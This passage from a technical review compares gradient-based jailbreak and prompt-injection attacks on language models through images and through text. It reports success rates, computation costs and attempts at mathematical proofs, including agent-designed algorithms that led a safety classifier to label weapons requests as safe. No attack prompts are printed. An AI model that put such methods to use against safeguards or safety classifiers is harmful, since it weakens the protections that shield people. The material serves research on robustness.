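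The new algorithms also worked outside the benchmark. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model hardened against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. With a budget of $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the best algorithms from Claude and Kimi made it output a fixed word in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned older method succeeded in 82%. No agent had worked on this model or on prompt injection.

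### Text attacks still fail unpredictably

No algorithm in *Claudini* is best everywhere. On Llama-2, version 82 did slightly worse than plain GCG and clearly worse than tuned GCG. Tuning ADC's settings on Qwen lowered its loss there from 8.62 to 5.24, but raised its loss on Llama-2 from 6.63 to 10.89, about the level of blind guessing. GCG++ had higher jailbreak rates than GCG in *PAL*, but in *Claudini* its average loss was 6.83, compared with 4.43 for GCG. Its advantage may depend on the kind of target, or on the settings.

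White-box image attacks were much more dependable across the many models that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Text attacks have also struggled against a more recent safety model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which reasons about a message before labelling it safe or unsafe. For each request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the attacker had 30 tokens and $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs to make the model label it safe. The best existing method, I-GCG, succeeded on 19 of 40 requests, and TAO, a method from 2026, succeeded on 12. In two separate runs, Claude designed algorithms that succeeded on 30 and 32. A defender who had tested the model only with published attacks would therefore have underestimated the danger, but even the better of the new algorithms failed on a fifth of the requests.

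A failure of this kind doesn't mean that no harmful text exists. Zephyr-R2D2 is a chatbot whose developers trained it to withstand token attacks such as GCG. Hu and colleagues quote a success rate of 0% for GCG on this model, and ADC+ reached 26.5%. But on the same benchmark TAP, in which a language model writes prompts in ordinary language and revises them, succeeded on 76.5% of requests. There was plenty of text that could jailbreak the model, and the gradient-based searches mostly missed it. (TAP's prompts can be much longer than 20 tokens, so they may lie outside the space that GCG searched.)

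All this evidence comes from models with public weights. An attacker can't compute gradients on the leading closed models, so these experiments don't show how well the same optimisers would work against them.

### Success, loss and computation

The gap between image and text attacks has nearly closed in success rates on older open chatbots, though it has not narrowed by every measure. GCG and its successors jailbreak Vicuna almost every time, and ADC+ and functional homotopy do the same to Llama-2, so a white-box image attack could hardly do better.

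Two attacks that both succeed almost every time may still differ greatly in strength. AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna and GCG on 99%, but when the task was to make the same model produce exact strings, they scored 25% and 88% over the same number of tests. GCG and ADC+ both succeeded on more than 99% of requests to Vicuna, but GCG took almost twice as long. To see a difference between images and text on these models, researchers would have to set a harder task or allow less computation.

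The final loss avoids this ceiling, but it means something only when both attacks have the same model and the same targets. The 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues met that condition and found a higher loss for text. AutoPrompt, the optimiser it used, came 20th of the 33 untuned methods that *Claudini* ranked by loss, so a modern optimiser would very probably have done better. Nobody can work out from *Claudini* how much better, because forcing ten random tokens is a different task from making 66 hateful sentences likely. (Even a perfect attack couldn't bring that loss to zero. One input has to make 66 sentences likely at once, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so the average loss per sentence is at least $\ln 66$, or about 4.2.)

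Image attacks keep their clearest lead in how little computation they need. By the formula in *Claudini*, 500 PGD steps on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads 256 image vectors and 50 text tokens take about $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, excluding the image encoder. Carlini and colleagues never needed more than 500 steps. The text benchmark allows about 16 times as much computation, and most methods still fail to force the target. The tasks differ, since Carlini and colleagues forced only one to three tokens, so the comparison is rough.

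Three studies allow a closer comparison by running PGD and GCG on the same or nearly the same model:

- Niu and colleagues attacked Llama-2 through images and through text. The images succeeded on 80.1% of new requests from the same class and GCG on 75.2%, while on other classes GCG led by 80.4% to 76.6%. The two are about level in success, but GCG took 30 times as long, even though the image attack's time included the conversion to text.
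- The Chameleon comparison by Rando and colleagues, with the continuous shortcut in place, fits the same pattern, though GCG's extra cost was much smaller there.
- *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes both attacks on a model that labels conversations with images as safe or unsafe. Each attack could take up to 100 steps, and each GCG step tested 64 substitutions, so a full GCG run needs about 22 times as many passes through the model. Most of the successful GCG attacks finished within 50 steps, which suggests that a one-word verdict is a fairly easy target.

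None of these studies repeats the 2023 experiment on its original model and targets, and all three use GCG rather than a stronger successor. If functional homotopy's fourfold saving applied to the comparison by Niu and colleagues, the text attack would still take about eight times as long as the image attack. Text attacks have also taken more work to develop. The image attacks use PGD much as Mądry and colleagues described it in 2017, while the best text optimiser in *Claudini* took years of work on dozens of methods and then about 80 rounds of redesign by an AI agent.

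## Attempts to prove that images are easier to attack

In 2023, Qi and colleagues had no guarantee that images are easier to attack than text. Experiments alone can't provide one, because a better text attack might succeed where earlier ones failed. Two works have since approached the question mathematically. Stanislav Fort proposed a scaling law for attacks on language models later that year, and a 2025 paper claims to prove that images are easier to attack.

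### What a guarantee would have to show

Fix a model, a target output, an image budget $\varepsilon$ and a number $k$ of text tokens. One possible guarantee is that the best allowed image reaches a lower loss than any text:

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x) \;<\; \min_{t \in V^k} \mathcal{L}(t)$$

The other guarantee a proof could give is that, even if an equally effective text attack exists, every method of finding it takes more computation than finding an image attack.

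Half of the first guarantee is easy to establish for a given model. An attacker who finds an image with a loss of 0.1 has proved that the left-hand side is at most 0.1. The other half is a claim about every possible text. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ texts, too many to check one by one, so the proof needs an argument that covers them all at once. Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind about outputs that no prompt can produce, but it covers only a single attention layer.

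Neither guarantee can follow from continuity and high dimension alone. Suppose an image encoder gives the language model the same vectors for every image. The model's image input still has 150,528 continuous values, but no image attack can work, while text attacks work as well as before. Nobody would build such an encoder, but it shows that a valid proof must also use some other property of the model.

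### Free embeddings include every text

For soft prompts, we can prove that the best one does at least as well as the best text of the same length, for every model and every target. Let $u^*$ be the embeddings of the best text of $k$ tokens. A soft prompt of $k$ vectors may use any vectors, including $u^*$, so it can always match that text.

The best soft prompt usually does strictly better than the best text. If the loss has a nonzero gradient $g$ at $u^*$, a small step $-\alpha g$ changes the loss by about $-\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2$, so some soft prompt near $u^*$ has a lower loss. A gradient of exactly zero at a token embedding would be a coincidence. But the argument puts no lower limit on the improvement, so it could be tiny.

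The same reasoning applies to computation. Anyone who finds text with a given loss can look up its embeddings and use them as a soft prompt, so finding a soft prompt with that loss takes at most one table lookup more than finding the text. In practice it takes far less computation, as the attacks on Llama-2 that took about nine steps showed, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### Images need not include any text

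An image attacker can't choose the vectors freely. Let $h(x)$ be the vectors that the encoder and projection produce from an image $x$. The attacker can reach only the set

$$R = \{\, h(x) : x \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon \,\}$$

and the proof for soft prompts works for images only if $R$ contains $u^*$, or something equally good.

In the toy model from the first section, the loss at the point $(x, y)$ was $(x-1)^2 + 9y^2$, and the best of the text attacker's three tokens reached 0.09. Suppose an image encoder can produce any point on the line $y = 0.5$ and no others. The image attacker can follow the gradient smoothly to the best point on the line, $(1, 0.5)$, but the loss there is 2.25, far worse than the text attacker's 0.09.

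Real encoders are also restricted in what they can output. A LLaVA model that turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each gives its language model 1,048,576 numbers computed from 150,528 pixel values. A smooth function can't fill a space with more dimensions than its input has, so images can produce almost none of the possible combinations of 256 vectors. An image might still be able to produce the embeddings of a particular text, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

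A near match would be enough if the loss changed slowly. Suppose some image produces vectors within distance $r$ of $u^*$, and the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Then

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(h(x)) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(u^*) + K r$$

A researcher could measure $r$ for a given model and text, but the provable values of $K$ for a network with dozens of layers are usually far too large for the bound to be useful.

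An attacker who can change both the image and the text does at least as well as one who can change only the text, because they can leave the image alone. This doesn't show which of the two inputs is easier to attack.

### Proving that the text search must cost more

Discrete problems can be provably harder than their continuous versions. Take the loss

$$(3x_1 + 5x_2 + 9x_3 - 10)^2$$

If each $x_i$ can be any number from 0 to 1, the attacker reaches zero loss with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 2/9$. If each must be 0 or 1, no choice adds up to 10, and the closest sum is 9, with a loss of 1. Gradient descent solves the continuous version quickly even with thousands of variables, because the loss is convex and so every local minimum is a global minimum. The 0-or-1 version includes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for all its cases would also give a fast method for a huge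 class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, continuity provably makes the search easier when the loss is convex. But a language model's loss is not convex, and without convexity the continuous problem can also be NP-hard.

The satisfiability problem shows why. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables meets a list of conditions, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". Represent each variable by a pixel value between 0 and 1, and add up two kinds of penalty:

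$$x_i - \max(0,\, 2x_i - 1) \qquad \text{for each pixel value}$$

$$\max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3) \qquad \text{for each condition}$$

The first penalty equals the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. When every pixel is 0 or 1, the second is zero if the values meet the condition and positive if they break it. The total is therefore zero only when every pixel is 0 or 1 and the values solve the original problem. A small neural network with ordinary units can compute this total, so deciding whether any image brings the network's loss to zero is as hard as satisfiability, which is NP-hard. This is true even though every pixel is continuous and the attacker can compute gradients almost everywhere.

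A proof that text attacks are NP-hard would therefore not separate them from image attacks, since both are hard in the worst case. Trained models may be much easier to attack than the worst case, and PGD's success on images suggests that image models are. Hardness results also describe how computation grows as problems get larger. They don't set a minimum number of forward passes for attacking one model with a fixed vocabulary and 20 positions, which the second guarantee would need.

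### What counting can prove

One lower limit on text attacks does hold for every model. Fix everything in the input except $a$ tokens that the attacker controls, and let the model always output its most likely next token. Each choice of the $a$ tokens leads to one output, so the attacker can produce at most $V^a$ different outputs, where $V$ is now the number of tokens in the vocabulary. There are $V^t$ possible targets of $t$ tokens. The share of targets that the attacker can reach is therefore at most

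$$\frac{V^a}{V^t} = V^{a-t}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token suffix can force at most one in 32,000 of the possible 21-token outputs, however good the search.

The limit also applies to the loss. For any given text, the probabilities of all the targets add up to one. Adding these up over all $V^a$ texts shows that the best achievable probability, averaged over targets, is at most $V^{a-t}$. The average over targets of the lowest achievable loss is then at least

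$$(t - a)\ln V$$

For targets five tokens longer than the attacker's text, this is about 52.

This is half of the first guarantee, because it covers every text. The other half would be showing that images can make a model output long random strings. Together, the two halves would prove that images work better than any shorter text at that task. The proof would depend on the number of possible inputs, not on whether they are continuous, so it would also hold for discrete images with enough possible values.

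The limit doesn't help with most jailbreaks, because their target openings are often no longer than the attacker's text and many different answers would count as a success. The random-target benchmark in *Claudini* is also within the limit, with 15 attack tokens for 10 target tokens.

### Fort's scaling law

Counting gives an upper bound on how much an attacker could control. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measures how much attackers control in practice. Fort hypothesizes that an attack's strength depends on the size of the space the attacker controls relative to the size of the output space.

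He worked with small text-only models. He chose a random sequence of tokens as the context and another as the target, and converted the context to embeddings. An optimiser then adjusted the vectors at the first $a$ positions for 300 steps, with no limit on how far they could move. Fort calls these vectors activations, but they are the embeddings that enter the first layer, so the attack is much like a soft prompt. For each $a$ he found $t_{\max}$, the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%. It grew in proportion to $a$:

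$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that the attacker can dictate for each position under attack.

Fort derives a prediction for $\kappa$ by counting bits. If each vector has $d$ numbers and the computer stores each number in $p$ bits, one position gives the attacker $dp$ bits to choose. Specifying one output token takes $\log_2 V$ bits. Suppose the attacker needs $\chi$ bits of input for each bit of output. Then $\chi \kappa \log_2 V = dp$, or

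$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

The counting argument above implies that $\chi$ can't be much below 1 for random targets. Fort's measurements show how far real attacks are from that limit.

| Model | Numbers per vector ($d$) | Output tokens per position ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
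| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

For Pythia-70M, $dp$ is 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits and an output token takes about 15.6 bits, so the counting limit is about 525 output tokens per position. The attack controlled 24. A single text token can control at most about one token of a random target, so in this setting free embeddings provably control more output tokens than text does with the same number of positions.

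(At one point the paper gives the number of possible vectors for $d = 512$ at 16 bits as $2^{2048}$. The correct number is $(2^{16})^{512} = 2^{8192}$. The mistake doesn't affect the other results, which use $dp$ directly.)

Fort stresses that $\chi$ varies little across model sizes spanning two orders of magnitude. Within the Pythia family, it stays between 15 and 25. But $\kappa$ differs by a factor of three between Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B, even though they have vectors of the same length and nearly the same vocabulary. The largest Pythia model also has a lower $\kappa$ than the next largest, despite its longer vectors. Dimension clearly matters, but so does something about how a model was trained or built.

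### Dimension varied while continuity stays fixed

The most useful of Fort's experiments for the common explanation is one in which he let the attacker change only a random fraction $f$ of the numbers in each vector. He also made one perturbation work for $n$ different pairs of context and target at once, which multiplies the amount of output to control. The results fitted

$$t_{\max} = \kappa \frac{f a}{n}$$

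On Pythia-1.4B, the estimate of $\kappa$ was about 119 from runs that varied only $a$ and $n$, and about 128 from runs that also varied $f$. Halving the fraction of numbers under attack thus has about the same effect as halving the number of positions. The input is continuous and gradients are available in every case, so the change in strength must come from the change in dimension.

Fort then compared these attacks with token substitution on Pythia-70M. In a context of 40 tokens, he went through the first $a$ positions in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each, and kept the best. For half the attacks to succeed, he had to replace 11.7 tokens to produce a target of one token, 16.7 for two and 33.4 for four. He summarises this as about eight input tokens for each output token, compared with 1/24 of a position when he could change the embeddings freely.

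Per position, changing embeddings is about 200 times as strong as substituting tokens. The bit count predicts a ratio of about 525, since one position offers 8,192 bits to the first attack and 15.6 to the second. The prediction is therefore off by a factor of 2.6, which the paper's introduction rounds to two. (Fort's average for text gives more weight to the less precise measurements. The usual weighting, which does the opposite, gives about ten input tokens per output token and brings the factor down to a little over two.)

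Token substitution needed 8.3 input bits per output bit, against 21.7 for free embeddings. This is better than its number of bits predicts, and it should have been much worse if discreteness were a severe handicap in itself. Fort suggests that this is because training taught the model to respond to tokens, not to arbitrary vectors. He concludes that turning text into tokens protects a model by shrinking the space an attacker controls. On this view, dimension explains most of the difference between the two attacks and continuity explains little.

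That conclusion is only as strong as the measurements behind it, and several things could change them. The token search was greedy. It visited each position once and never went back, so a better search would have needed fewer tokens. The *Claudini* benchmark gives an idea of how much room there was. Starting the search from the target itself gave nearly perfect solutions there with 1.5 input tokens per output token. That was on Qwen-2.5-7B, a much larger and more capable model, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Fort's figure for text could be several times too pessimistic. The close match between the two attacks would then have been partly luck. (A longer optimisation might have improved the embedding attack as well.)

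The match also depends on the number format. If Fort had stored the same vectors with 32 bits per number, $\chi$ for free embeddings would have doubled to about 43, although the attacker would have gained hardly any control. Fort acknowledges that a model probably doesn't use all 16 bits. If only six of them affect the output, $\chi$ falls to about eight, and the agreement with text becomes almost exact.

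His comparison covers what each attack can reach but leaves out how much computation it takes. Trying every token at eight positions takes about 402,000 forward passes. If a backward pass again counts as three forward passes, 300 steps on the embeddings take the equivalent of 1,200 forward passes. So continuity could still explain most of the difference in computation, even if dimension explains most of the difference in reach.

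Fort expected vision-language models to be vulnerable to his attack because they put image vectors directly into the language model. But his bit count, applied naively to pixels, predicts far too much control. It gives about 350,000 bits for an image whose pixel values can each change by at most 2/255, which at 20 input bits per output bit should be enough to control more than 1,000 tokens. Yet such images could not make LLaVA output one fixed sentence in Bailey and colleagues' experiments. Fort had left attacks with a size limit for future work, and this result suggests that his law doesn't extend to them unless it accounts for how far each value can move.

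### A claimed proof from certified radii

In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues claim, unlike Fort, to have proved that changes to an image distort a model's output more than changes to its text. They argue that the certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the output, is smaller for images than for text.

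Certified radii of this kind come from randomised smoothing. A defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer under the noise, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed model's answer can't change as long as the input moves by less than

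$$r_{img} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. More noise or a clearer majority gives a larger radius.

For text, Wang and colleagues take a formula from Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, a method for certifying text classifiers. The noise there consists of replacing words with synonyms at random, with closer synonyms more likely. A parameter $\omega$ controls how quickly the probability falls as synonyms become more distant. The radius is

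$$r_{text} = \max\left\{\frac{1}{2\omega}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\omega}\ln(1 - p_A + p_B)\right\}$$

Wang and colleagues state as a corollary that $r_{img} < r_{text}$. The lemma behind it takes limits outside the range of probabilities it assumes, and the corollary is also false. With $\sigma = \omega = 1$, it fails in the first two rows below.

| $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Image radius | Text radius |
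|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.253 | 0.223 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.524 | 0.511 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.282 | 1.609 |

For the first row, $\Phi^{-1}(0.6)$ is 0.253 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.4)$ is −0.253, so half their difference is 0.253. The value for text is the larger of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 = 0.203$ and $-\ln 0.8 = 0.223$.

Changing the noise settings can reverse which radius is larger in any row. At the same probabilities, doubling $\sigma$ doubles the image radius and makes it the larger one in all four rows. Halving $\omega$ instead doubles the text radius and makes that the larger one in all four. The corollary doesn't tie $\sigma$ to $\omega$, so which radius is larger reflects the defender's choice of noise, not a property of images or text.

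The image radius is 0.253 when a change is measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The paper presents its image formula only as an upper limit on this radius, but the formula is also a proven guarantee for changes measured by Euclidean length. The sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length, so the guarantee covers any change with a sum below 0.253. The paper therefore can't be defended by arguing that the true radius might be smaller. The corollary also assumes that the text encoder can stretch distances by a factor of at least 1, but neither formula contains that factor.

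A repaired corollary would still compare radii measured in different units. The image radius measures changes in brightness, while the text radius counts steps along a list of synonyms ordered by similarity. In Zhang and colleagues' example, replacing "good" with "excellent" is one step and replacing it with "admirable" is four. A text radius of 0.223 is less than one step, so it doesn't protect against even one substitution. An image radius of 0.253 covers brightness changes that add up to about 64 levels. Comparing the two radii meaningfully would require knowing how many brightness levels are equivalent to one synonym step.

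More recent work shows how difficult such a conversion is. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes certified radii for a toy text classifier, measured as distances between embeddings. It compares these radii with the distances between words and their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. The smallest radius was well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling, so it would not cover a typical typo. A radius 50 times as large fell within the range of distances between synonyms. The paper presents this conversion as a rough guide, not a formal guarantee.

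### Why a correct version would not be enough

Certified radii are lower limits on robustness, and a model's actual robustness may exceed them by different amounts for images and text. A smaller certified radius for images would therefore show that defenders can guarantee less robustness for images, but it would not show that images are easier to attack.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, while the attacks in the earlier sections target ordinary models, which may behave quite differently. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) conjectures that adding Gaussian noise to an adversarial image greatly weakens the attack, because the attacker tuned the perturbation to one exact input. If so, smoothing removes much of the vulnerability that makes image attacks so effective.

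The corollary also would not meet either requirement for a guarantee. It concerns whether small changes to a starting input can change the first output token to anything else. Like the concentration theorems, it therefore does not establish the lowest loss a jailbreaker can reach when free to choose any input, or the computation needed to reach it.

High dimension does appear in one part of the analysis, where Wang and colleagues quote a known limit on the radius that Gaussian smoothing can certify when the attacker may change every pixel by a fixed amount. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pixel values. For 150,528 values with $\sigma = 1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, it is 0.016, or about 4/255. But this limit applies to only one method of certification, and the corollary doesn't use it. The corollary uses a formula that doesn't include the dimension.

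*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, the version that appeared at NeurIPS later in 2025, keeps both formulas and the corollary. The numbers in the table contradict the statement itself, so it cannot be proved in that form.

### The experiments that accompany the proof

Wang and colleagues also tested sensitivity directly. They replaced words in prompts with synonyms, added random noise to images, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The noise changed them more, but that result depends on how much noise they added and how many words they replaced, and again there is no common scale for comparing the two. Random noise is also a poor stand-in for an attack, as the linear example showed. A fair test would compare an optimised image with optimised text.

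Their own image attack is much better evidence that images are dangerous. With changes of at most 4/255, it jailbroke four open models on 88% to almost 100% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. In a separate test, it made the models output exact, chosen sentences about 90% of the time. But these success rates aren't compared with those of a text attack, so they can't show that images are easier to attack.

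A continuous search can evidently work poorly too, since plain PGD failed to give exact control over LLaVA's output in trials by Wang and colleagues. They replaced the projection step with a smooth function that keeps every pixel within its budget, and added momentum. On Phi-3, the two changes together raised the success rate from 71% to 96% and cut the average number of steps from 104 to 26. They report that control becomes harder as the target output gets longer, as one would expect from Fort's law.
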